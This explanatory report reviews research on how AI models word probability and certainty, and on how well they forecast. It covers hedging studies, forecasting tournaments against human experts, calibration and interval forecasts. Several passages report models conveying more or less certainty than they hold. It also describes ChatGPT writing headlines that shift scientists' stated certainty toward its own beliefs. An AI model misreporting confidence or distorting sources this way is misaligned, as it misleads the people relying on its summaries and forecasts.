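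*‘Probably’ doesn’t mean the same thing to your AI* (Kejriwal, 2026), a plain-language account of the research, suggests that the gaps between models and people may arise because models average over conflicting uses of a word in their training data, while people rely more on context and personal experience.

### From a forecast to a phrase

An assistant that reports someone else's statistical forecast has to turn data into words. Tang and colleagues gave GPT-4 twenty measured heights, twelve of them below 99, and asked it to choose a phrase for the chance that the next one would be below 99. It did better than random choice but was far from consistent. It scored well on one measure by giving the same answer to every version of a question, so its results depend heavily on the scoring method.

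Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, ran a larger test with nine models. They first simulated forecasts like those a statistical model might produce. Each forecast was a list of 100 estimates of the same probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, drawn from a bell-shaped curve with two settings. The peak of the curve, *m*, represents the likelihood and ranged from 5% to 95%. The concentration, *k*, works like the number of past observations behind the forecast, so a higher *k* bunches the estimates more tightly. It ranged from 50 to 950. Combining each of ten values of *m* with each of ten values of *k* gave 100 forecasts.

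The researchers then placed each list in a short scenario, such as a flood warning, a cancer diagnosis or a bet. The model had to choose one of seven likelihood phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven phrases for how certain the forecast was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

The score checks whether stronger phrases go with higher values. It takes every pair of forecasts that received different phrases and awards one point if the forecast with the stronger phrase has the higher value, half a point for a tie and nothing if the order is wrong. It then applies a penalty for unused phrases, where *g* is the number of phrases the model used:

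$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points}}{\text{number of pairs}} \times \frac{\log g}{\log 7}$$

Suppose a model calls a 25% forecast "unlikely", a 65% forecast "very likely" and an 85% forecast "likely". Two of the three pairs are in the right order, and the model used three phrases, so it scores 0.67 × 0.56 ≈ 0.38.

For likelihood the score uses *m*, and for sureness it uses *k*. The researchers later re-scored the sureness phrases by the variance of each forecast, a measure of how widely its estimates spread. These are the results for four of the models:

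| Model | Likelihood | Sureness, scored by *k* | Sureness, re-scored by spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Olmo3 7B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

A model can rank likelihood phrases correctly and still use them with unusual meanings, so the researchers also compared the phrases with published numerical ranges. GPT-5.4's choices were off by 8 points on average, while most other models were off by 24 to 41 points. The models tended to choose phrases that were too strong, although GPT-5.4's bias was only one point. The word-to-number test would lead us to expect the opposite, since a model that attaches high numbers to words should choose weaker words for a given number. The tests used different models and benchmarks, but the mismatch is a reason not to infer how a model writes from how it defines its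 words.

GPT-5.4 chose the same phrase every time it saw the same forecast, for both likelihood and confidence, so a user could not have discovered the problem by asking again.

The 0.37 partly reflects how the test measures sureness. The spread of a forecast depends on *m* as well as *k*, because estimates near 0% or 100% have less room to vary. A forecast centred on 45% with *k* = 150 has a standard deviation of about 4.0 percentage points, while one centred on 5% with *k* = 50 has about 3.5. The 45% forecast is therefore surer when measured by *k* but less sure when measured by spread. The original scoring used *k*, so a model that judged sureness by the visible scatter of the estimates would lose points. Re-scoring by spread did not change GPT-5.4's phrases or vocabulary penalty, so the whole rise to 0.57 came from better agreement in the ordering.

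The vocabulary penalty also lowers the scores. A model that used only two of the seven phrases could score at most 0.36, even if it put every pair in order. All the models kept to a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", and the researchers concede that some of this may be appropriate restraint. The simulated forecasts partly support that view, since even the widest had a standard deviation of only about 7 points, with most of its estimates between 31% and 59%. Models lost points for never using "completely uncertain", although few people would describe even that forecast this way.

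Even so, a score of 0.57 is far below 0.96, and there are good reasons to expect "how sure" to be harder to word than "how likely". The seven likelihood phrases are the IPCC's, with published percentages that a model may have learned, but no comparable scale defines how many observations make a forecast "highly certain". Stating *m* and *k* in the prompt did not improve the scores, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the wording step rather than the arithmetic. The question is also ambiguous. The sample prompt defines uncertainty as uncertainty in the predicted risk, while some of the instructions ask "how uncertain the event is", which could mean how close it is to 50%.

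This is another reason for the heat-pump memo to describe the two undecided parties instead of labelling its 55% "somewhat certain".

### When the model disagrees with the speaker

Assistants also summarise forecasts that other people have expressed in words. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ten models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, could separate a speaker's certainty from what the models themselves knew. In a typical question, a named person believed something was "likely", and the model had to give the probability that person had in mind.

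When a statement was impossible to check, such as whether someone's boss has two pets, eight of the ten models gave numbers much like those of 94 human participants. The researchers then used general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. The speaker's words should have meant the same whether the statement was true or false, but six of the better models gave numbers averaging 7 points lower for false statements, a much larger gap than people showed. For the word "possible", the gap was almost 50 points.

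The same bias can affect summaries. In June 2024 the researchers gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, in which scientists called a finding "probable". When the finding was that humans are the main driver of climate change, ChatGPT wrote a headline saying that scientists "conclude" this. When it was a supposed link between vaccines and autism, ChatGPT wrote "suggests possible link". Neither headline reports what the scientists in the passage said, though many readers will prefer the cautious one. An assistant summarising a bank's outlook could similarly make the forecasts that fit its training data sound more certain and the rest less certain. These models are old, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

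### Estimating a model's own certainty

To judge whether a model's wording faithfully reflects its certainty, researchers need to estimate that certainty without relying on the wording. Liu and Cohan repeatedly sample new answers from the model and use another language model to check whether each one contradicts the original sentence. Their estimate is the share that do not, so if three of ten answers contradict the sentence, the model's estimated certainty is 0.7.

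Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model's words of certainty can usefully describe how consistent its answers are. "I am confident" would tell the user that the model would probably give the same answer again. They argue that models can use words this way because doing so depends only on their internal state, whereas knowing which answers are wrong may require information they lack. In the studies they review, a model's confidence signal typically ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 70–85% of the time. In their simulation near the bottom of that range, a model that withheld doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also have to withhold 52% of its correct ones. Hedging would let readers see those answers, but it would not help with wrong answers that the model gives every time.

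A model's certainty can also be estimated from its token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each candidate for the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A model that gives "1961" a probability of 0.95 appears more certain than one that splits its probability between "1961" and "1962". But a model can also split its probability between "fell" and "declined", which would make little difference to the meaning of a forecast. As with repeated sampling, a 90% chance that the model answers "yes" is not a forecast that the event is 90% likely. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* that the scores behind these probabilities are often hidden from users and that repeated sampling is expensive.

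Whether a model sounds too cautious or too sure can depend on how its certainty is measured. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* uses three measures, based on token probabilities, repeated sampling and the model's internal activations. When an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved competition mathematics problems, its wording rated 0.83 for decisiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. Its certainty was 0.91 by token probabilities, 0.76 by internal activations and 0.73 by repeated sampling. On average, the model sounded too cautious by the token measure and too sure by the other two. The token figure also depends on a conversion that divides a raw score by 8 and caps the result at 1, so it isn't the probability that an answer is correct.

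None of the three measures is a substitute for accuracy. On very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B's reasoning steps had an average certainty of 0.70, as measured by repeated sampling, but only 11% of its answers were right.

### Whether the wording follows the certainty

A model could use words in its own way and still be informative. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever its certainty was about 80%, users could learn to read "perhaps" as 80%. Liu and Cohan looked for such meanings by averaging the certainty of all the sentences in which a model used a given hedge. The averages were fairly reliable within one set of questions but less so across all 11 sets, with GPT-5's error rising from 0.11 to 0.26.

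Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rises only from 0.08 to 0.12, but the average certainty behind its different hedges hardly varied, so one number would have predicted nearly all of them. The order of its hedges by certainty also changed a good deal between sets of questions, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Many other models kept a steadier order, but mainly because sentences without a hedge ranked as the most certain. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With these models, a reader learns more from whether a sentence has a hedge than from which hedge it is.

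Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, asked GPT-4o to include expressions of certainty in its answers, then calculated the value for each expression that best predicted whether the answer was correct. On a set of science questions, the value for "very likely" was 0.36, compared with 0.85 when people interpret the phrase. For "almost certain", it was 0.68, compared with 0.92. These values reflect how often the answers were right and do not directly measure GPT-4o's certainty under repeated sampling. If GPT-4o usually sounds sure, it may write "very likely" mostly on questions that are hard for it.

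The exact values are less reliable than the general finding. "Likely" on its own had a value of 0.00, which would mean that answers containing it were almost never right, and three quite different expressions, including "very likely", had the same value of 0.355. These results suggest that some expressions were rare in the 300 questions per subject used to calculate the values.

Duan and colleagues also show that how well a model's wording signals correctness depends heavily on the subject. They assigned GPT-4o's expressions of certainty the numerical values people usually give them. On science questions, these values separated right from wrong answers better than two standard measures based on token probabilities and repeated sampling. On school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance.

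Wording can still be a useful signal. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that hedging language indicated correctness better than token probabilities or the percentages models stated. Hedged answers can be less accurate on average even if no single hedge has a fixed meaning. The benefit also varies between products. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) found gaps of up to 44% between expressed certainty and accuracy in five commercial models. Strong and weak wording matched correctness perfectly in some cases and was misleading in others.

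An unhedged statement also doesn't mean that the model has checked anything. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review* in which ChatGPT had to identify news articles from excerpts. It was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses.

Better prompts have helped only partly. Telling a model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty can bring its wording closer to human usage. But when Liu and Cohan tried such a prompt on four models, the models' certainty varied even less from one hedge to another. In reasoning models, prompts of this kind largely failed to make the wording match the model's certainty more closely, and training a model to reason did not help on its own. Another approach is to retrain a model specifically to choose hedges that match its certainty.

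### From quiz answers to forecasts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from quiz questions, synthetic numbers or isolated words. A quiz question has a settled answer, so a model that knows the answer should be certain, but even a well-informed forecaster often should not be. Models may hedge differently when the outcome is still undecided than when their training data has gaps, and these studies don't show whether they do.

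The tests also restrict the language. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues allowed only phrases from their two lists, and Liu and Cohan told models to use at most one hedge per sentence. A real memo might say that a cut "could well come sooner than markets expect if inflation eases", which contains two hedges, a comparison and a condition. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* leaves out comparisons because "more likely" could describe a rise from 10% to 15% or from 40% to 90%.

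A more direct test would compare an assistant's forecast with what readers infer from its writing. Researchers could ask the assistant for the probability of ratification in several separate conversations, then have it write a memo from the same information without giving a number. People who had seen only the memo would say what probability it conveyed. If the assistant's figures averaged 55% and the readers' answers averaged 80%, the gap would be 25 points. Repeating the test with the number included in the memo would show how much stating it narrows the gap.

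## Event forecasts by AI, scored against what happened

Live tournaments test whether an AI's probabilities are accurate, regardless of how it words them. The organisers ask questions that nobody can answer yet, collect forecasters' probabilities before a deadline, and score them once they know the outcomes.

The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament from January to April 2026 for 173 AI systems, or bots. A typical question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March. Bots had 90 minutes per question to find the relevant news and submit a forecast. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their track records, answered about a third of the questions and had three days for each. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

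When bots forecast events that haven't happened yet, the outcomes can't leak to them through training data or searches. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that was tested mostly on past events, where leakage is hard to prevent. If a question asks whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December 2024, even a search for "Google stock price analysis" may return an article containing the answer. Telling the search tool to exclude later articles doesn't always help, because web pages are hard to date. The researchers estimated that about 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, though their checks suggested that this barely affected the scores.

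Live tests avoid the problem but tend to use short-term questions. The Metaculus questions all resolved by May, so the results are little evidence of how accurate a five-year forecast would be.

### Where accuracy stands

Metaculus compares the combined forecast of the ten professionals with that of ten leading bots, which it selects using questions the professionals didn't answer. If the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability of *p* and the bots gave it *b*, the bots' score is

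$$100 \times \ln(b/p)$$

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the average scores for all six rounds. The last column of the table below converts each average into the probability the bots would have given an outcome that the professionals put at 70%.

| Round | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of 70% |
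|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64.0% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) | 69.8% |

The p-value for summer 2026 means that if the teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5% of the time. The large human lead of 2025 has gone, but the p-value doesn't prove that the teams are equal. The spring interval, for example, is compatible with a bot equivalent anywhere from 66.7% to 71.7%.

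The result applies to a team of the best bots. When Wilson combined all 274 bots in the summer round, their score fell to −12.08. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the other main comparison, ForecastBench. Half its questions come from data series such as share prices. The other half come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as a probability. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The p-value was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.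 Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. FRI considered the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

Some sceptics have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had written that they could not compete. He works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, so he isn't a neutral observer, but he could also point to the summer Metaculus Cup, an open competition in which bots held five of the top ten places in August.

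### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects FRI's comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer, but it is right that the human scores date from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss questions in teams, which tend to beat individuals. The AI systems have mostly answered later questions, so FRI has to adjust for differences in difficulty. FRI acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026.

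Much of this objection does not apply to the Metaculus rounds, where professionals forecast the same questions as the bots in the same weeks and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. Good Judgment cited these rounds as evidence of a large human lead, which was accurate for mid-2025 but not for spring 2026. Its complaint about the choice of questions is harder to dismiss, because its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, while some of ForecastBench's market questions concern World Cup goals or temperature records.

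Analysts also disagree about how much the systems add to the information they are given. ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) tested 527 entrants, correcting for the number of tests because a few entrants would look good by luck. Dominus concluded that 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown and that none clearly beat it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close.

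The test was stricter than that description suggests, because it used the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt and somewhat more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084. FRI told Dominus that the newer price is the right reference because entrants can use tools to look things up. Even against the older price, three-quarters of leaderboard entries did no better than copying it. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where answering 50% every time scores 50 and copying the price would have scored 70.9.

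An AI system that forecasts less accurately than the market may still add information that market prices lack. Alur and colleagues hid market prices from their system on 76 ForecastBench questions, and it scored 0.085, compared with 0.096 for the prices (lower is better). On a harder set from 322 actively traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, but combining the two forecasts gave a better score than either alone.

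Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market while relying heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was below 90% for a time. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but one correct forecast can't show that 100% was justified. A forecast of 92% would have received a Brier score of 0.0064, only slightly worse than a perfect 0.

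For the heat-pump firm, a forecast of the central bank's decision should therefore start from market prices. An AI forecast could add more on ratification, which few people are likely to trade on, but without a market price it is also harder to check whether the AI's forecast is reasonable.

### How often is a 90% forecast right?

A leaderboard can't answer this, because its average score mixes calibration with resolution. Statisticians separate the two by grouping forecasts with similar probabilities:

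$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Group *k* contains *n*ₖ forecasts with an average probability of *p*ₖ, and *ō*ₖ is the share of those events that happened. Across all *N* forecasts, the share is *ō*. The reliability term measures miscalibration, so lower is better.

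Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, calculated these terms for Claude Opus on about 1,500 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved after mid-2025. They tested versions 4.1 and 4.6 but don't say which these figures describe. The model saw only the question and could not search for news. Its score was 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. The square root of 0.012 is about 0.11, so the model's probabilities typically missed the actual frequencies by about 11 percentage points. Because this is an average over the whole scale, it doesn't show whether events the model rated 90% likely happened more or less often than that.

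Studies conflict on whether AI models are overconfident or underconfident in their forecasts. Li and colleagues cite KalshiBench, a 2025 test on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, which found leading models systematically overconfident. Most did worse than a forecaster who gave every question the same probability, equal to the overall share of events that happened. Alur and colleagues found instead that models gave probabilities too close to 50%. A model might give 60% to an event with a true chance of 85%, or 95% to something already certain, on the grounds that surprises happen.

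They corrected this with Platt scaling, which in their version multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3, or about 1.73:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \sqrt{3}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The correction leaves 50% unchanged but raises 60% to 67%, 80% to 92% and 90% to 98%. On 498 ForecastBench questions, it improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. It makes a forecast worse whenever the original was on the wrong side of 50%, so it helps only a forecaster who is usually on the right side.

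Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings teaches models to hedge. Their system also averages ten separate forecasts, which may add to the hedging. If five runs find a decisive article and answer 95%, while the other five miss it and answer 55%, the average is 75%, which is lower than the article justifies. The superforecasters' median forecasts seem to have the same problem, since the multiplier that most improved them was 1.72.

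A single answer from an assistant that hasn't read the news could easily be overconfident instead. Suppose that events it puts at 80% happen only 65% of the time. Raising its 80% to 92% would increase the part of the Brier score due to miscalibration from 0.15² ≈ 0.02 to 0.27² ≈ 0.07. A correction therefore needs to be based on the same system's record on similar questions. When Alur and colleagues fitted their correction on a different set of questions, the score improved only to 0.1104.

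Users can't look up a general hit rate for events that an AI puts at 90%. A firm could keep a record for its own assistant, but it would learn only slowly whether the assistant is well calibrated. If 16 of the first 20 events the assistant puts at 90% happen, it could still be perfectly calibrated, but 16 is also the number to expect if such events happen only 80% of the time.

According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most prize-winning bot builders average several forecasts, recalibrate the result and cap the highest and lowest probabilities. The caps are partly a response to the scoring. If an event happens, a bot that gave it a 0.1% chance scores 300 points lower than one that gave it 2%, so a single mistake can ruin a bot's results for the season. The use of caps is therefore not necessarily evidence that a bot's extreme forecasts are usually wrong.

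### Specialised systems and ordinary assistants

The leaders in these tournaments are specialized forecasting systems, not the assistants that most people consult. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model review their reasoning before giving a final probability. In the Bridgewater system, ten agents research the question separately, then a supervising agent looks for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them.

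The Bridgewater system's extra steps account for much of its accuracy. On the 498 ForecastBench questions, it had a Brier score of 0.1076 (lower is better), compared with 0.1221 for OpenAI's o3 on its own and 0.1110 for the superforecasters. People can get much of that gain without special software. A single forecast with search scored 0.1182 on average, and averaging ten of them lowered the score to 0.1140. Someone using an ordinary assistant can ask for a probability in several new conversations, check that the assistant searched for current news each time, and average the answers.

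Li and colleagues show that a model may add little without that search. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the Polymarket questions, while a constant forecast at the overall frequency scored 0.216. Opus 4.6 did slightly but significantly worse than the older Opus 4.1. Sonnet 4.6 did no better than the older Sonnet 4.5, even though its training data ran to January 2026 and could have included the outcomes of about 480 of its 1,152 questions.

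Metaculus also enters bots that give different models the same short prompt and a news search. In the second quarter of 2025, the best one, using o3, came 2nd out of 96 bots. In spring 2026, the best one, using GPT-5.1, came 18th out of 173. Metaculus estimates that a good set of research and forecasting steps improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying model. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models about six months behind specialised systems and expects them to match top human forecasters by the end of 2026. On either estimate, today's best specialised results are a reasonable guide to how well ordinary assistants will soon forecast the same kinds of question.

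### Forecasts with an "if"

Policy advice usually depends on a decision that nobody has made yet. A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as heat pump sales rising if the government introduces a subsidy. A causal forecast estimates how much the subsidy itself would change that probability. Sales can be less likely to rise when the government introduces a subsidy than when it doesn't, even if the subsidy itself makes a rise more likely.

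Suppose that a weak and a strong economy are equally likely, and that the government would introduce the subsidy 80% of the time in a weak economy but only 20% of the time in a strong one. The chances that sales rise are:

| | With the subsidy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak economy | 40% | 30% |
| Strong economy | 80% | 70% |

The subsidy adds 10 points in either economy. But a government that introduces it is probably facing a weak economy, so the correct conditional forecasts are:

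$$\text{with the subsidy: } 0.8 \times 40\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 48\%$$

$$\text{without it: } 0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 70\% = 62\%$$

A minister who compared the two numbers would conclude that the subsidy reduces sales, although both forecasts are perfectly accurate.

Asking about each economy separately solves the problem here. Alexander describes how AI systems could do this for many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which a machine could handle but are far too many for a human team. The method works only if the list includes the factors that influence both the decision and the outcome. Alexander knows of no study of how well it works in practice.

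Some evidence suggests that skill on plain questions doesn't carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reports that FRI tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them, apparently because they didn't fully understand the concept. The forecasting researchers he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions. The Bridgewater results cover only unconditional yes-or-no events.

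Plain questions may also reward forecasters for expecting little to change, a habit that is less useful for policy advice. Metaculus's standard prompt tells models that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, and 67% of the yes-or-no questions in its spring tournament resolved as "no". A new policy is meant to change the status quo, so a forecaster who has done well this way may have little insight into its effects.

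Conditional forecasts are slow to check because the organisers can score them only if the condition comes true. Causal forecasts are even harder to check. If the heat-pump firm builds its plant and the rival lowers prices, nobody will see what the rival would have done without the plant. FRI is trying to avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and replay the game many times. The replays give them a correct answer to compare with the AI's forecast, but only for a world much simpler than a real economy.

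### Economic and political questions in a war

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested forecasts by models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash at 11 moments in the Middle East conflict between 27 February and 6 March 2026. The war began after the models' training data ended. The researchers gave the models only articles from before each moment and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. They found the models more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on politically ambiguous ones involving many actors.

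That is plausible, since a halt in gas production has fairly predictable consequences, while leaders may deliberately hide their intentions. But the evidence is thin, because only two of the 11 moments, with ten questions at most, belong to the economic theme, and the outcomes of one week of war are closely connected. The researchers warn against treating the study as a benchmark. They counted an event as not having happened if it hadn't occurred by the time of writing, at least a week later, even though it could still happen.

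The Polymarket results don't show a consistent weakness in politics either. On the same 34 geopolitical questions, Opus 4.1 scored 0.102, its best result on any topic with at least 20 questions, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, its worst.

On the day before the first strikes, all the models in the war study treated American military action as imminent when asked about it directly. When asked whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave that a fairly high probability too, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed closer to its first answer. The heat-pump firm can run a simple version of this check by asking, in separate conversations, for the chance that parliament ratifies the agreement this year and the chance that it doesn't. If the answers are 55% and 65%, they total more than 100%, so the firm knows before the vote that at least one is wrong.

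## AI forecasts of prices, growth and company results

Most business forecasts estimate a quantity, such as next year's sales, the inflation rate or a share price. Any single figure will probably be a little wrong, so forecasters show how certain they are by the width of the range they give around it. The heat-pump memo, for example, gave an 80% probability that sales would be between 40 and 60 million euros.

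Suppose the firm looks back at ten of its 80% intervals and finds that five outcomes fell inside them, which is 50% coverage. If the intervals had been the right width and the outcomes unrelated, five or fewer would have fallen inside only about 3% of the time, so the intervals were very probably too narrow. The evidence would be weaker if all ten forecasts covered the same year, because one recession could cause several misses.

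Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since a range from zero to a billion euros will always contain the outcome. The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, penalises both width and misses:

$$\text{interval score} = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times \text{distance from the range to the outcome}$$

*l* and *u* are the lower and upper ends of the range, and α is the probability left outside it. An 80% interval therefore has α = 0.2, and each million euros by which the outcome misses the range adds 10 points to the score. The distance is zero when the outcome falls inside the range, and lower scores are better.

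| 80% interval for sales (million euros) | Score if sales are 50 | Score if sales are 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 48 to 52 | 4 | 134 |
| 40 to 60 | 20 | 70 |
| 30 to 70 | 40 | 40 |

Like the Brier score, this is a proper scoring rule. Forecasters get the best expected score on an 80% interval when they believe the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below it and a 10% chance of falling above it.

### How finance chiefs do

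For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of the US stock market from finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, between 2001 and 2011. Each executive gave an expected return on the S&P 500 for the next year, a low figure with a 1-in-10 chance that the return would be lower, and a high figure with a 1-in-10 chance that it would be higher. The actual return should have fallen between the low and high figures 80% of the time, but it did so 36.3% of the time. These ranges were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, while the middle 80% of actual one-year returns spanned 42.2 points.

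Everyone who answered in the same quarter was predicting the same number, so there were far fewer outcomes than forecasts. The period also included the 2008 financial crisis, but coverage was only 59% even in the calmest quarters.

*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) found no systematic bias in the executives' central forecasts. After a miss, the executives widened their ranges considerably, but not by enough. Executives who gave narrow ranges for the market also gave narrow ranges for their own firms' projects. Their firms tended to invest and borrow more, although Ben-David and colleagues could not establish that overconfidence was the cause.

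### GPT-4o and stock returns

In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o nearly the same question after testing how it interprets a series of past returns. They recreated 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the coming week. They gave GPT-4o 12 weeks of returns for each stock, but not the stock's name.

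The model's stock rankings gave the latest week's returns more than ten times as much weight as the previous week's, compared with about three times for the human players. Weekly returns tended to reverse, so both the model and the people favoured stocks that then did slightly worse.

GPT-4o's forecasts extended recent returns even when the data showed no such trend. The simulated market returns ranged from series in which a good month was usually followed by a bad one to series in which good months came in runs. The weight GPT-4o gave the latest month hardly changed, staying between 5.9 and 6.6. Relabelling the stock returns as company cash flows also made little difference, so a firm that pastes in its quarterly sales could get forecasts with the same tendency.

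To test the ranges, the researchers drew 50 months between 1926 and 2023 and picked ten stocks for each. They gave GPT-4o five to ten years of monthly returns for each stock and asked it to forecast the next month's return. Its expected return averaged 2.0%, compared with actual averages of 1.38% in the data it was given and 1.12% in the months that followed. Fewer than 1% of its forecasts were negative.

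GPT-4o's 80% intervals contained 69.3% of the returns. The range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the same historical data, which a spreadsheet formula can calculate, would have contained 78.0%. Most of the error was at the top. Returns fell below GPT-4o's range 11.4% of the time, close to the correct 10%, but rose above it 19.3% of the time. A stock can lose at most 100% but can gain far more, and GPT-4o's ranges left too little room for extreme gains even though its average forecast was too high. If its sales forecasts have the same flaw, a firm that relies on its ranges would prepare properly for a bad year but build too little capacity for a very good one.

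Better prompts did little to correct these biases. The researchers tried four prompts. Three told GPT-4o to think step by step, apply a suitable statistical model or avoid human biases, and the fourth gave it a summary of research on the bias in question. In forecasts of the whole market, the summary worked best, cutting the weight on the latest month from 9.17 to 6.21. But none of the prompts fixed the optimism or raised the top of the range enough. GPT-4o could describe these biases correctly when asked, but its forecasts still showed them. In a January 2026 talk, summarised in Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, Green suggested that fixing them would require changing the models themselves, for example by fine-tuning.

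How the data was presented affected the forecasts more than the instructions did. GPT-4o's forecasts were 1.76 percentage points a month higher when it was given past returns as a bar chart than when it was given the same history as a line chart of prices. Its forecasts of the average monthly return over the next ten years averaged 4.11%. At that rate, an investment would grow to about 125 times its original value over the ten years, compared with about five times at the historical rate of 1.38%. Users can catch errors of this kind by calculating what a forecast implies over several years.

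*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* has become more critical of the models' forecast ranges. The abstract of the 2024 version called language models "better at gauging risks than humans". The 2025 version still describes GPT-4o's miscalibration as much less severe than the executives', but its abstract emphasises that the ranges are too narrow. The comparison with executives is unequal because they forecast the whole market a year ahead without a table of past returns, while GPT-4o forecast single stocks one month ahead with up to 120 months of data. The historical percentiles are a fairer benchmark, and they did better than GPT-4o.

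### Ranges from newer models

Newer models also give ranges that are too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 quantities, such as the silver market's supply deficit in 2025. About a quarter of the questions concerned business, finance or technology. The answers came from news published between September 2025 and January 2026, and the models could search only articles from before September. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 79.1% of its intervals containing the correct answer, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 did worst, at 61.5%. Some questions were closer to look-ups than forecasts, such as the confirmed death toll of an aircraft that had already crashed, which should have made it easier for the models to score well.

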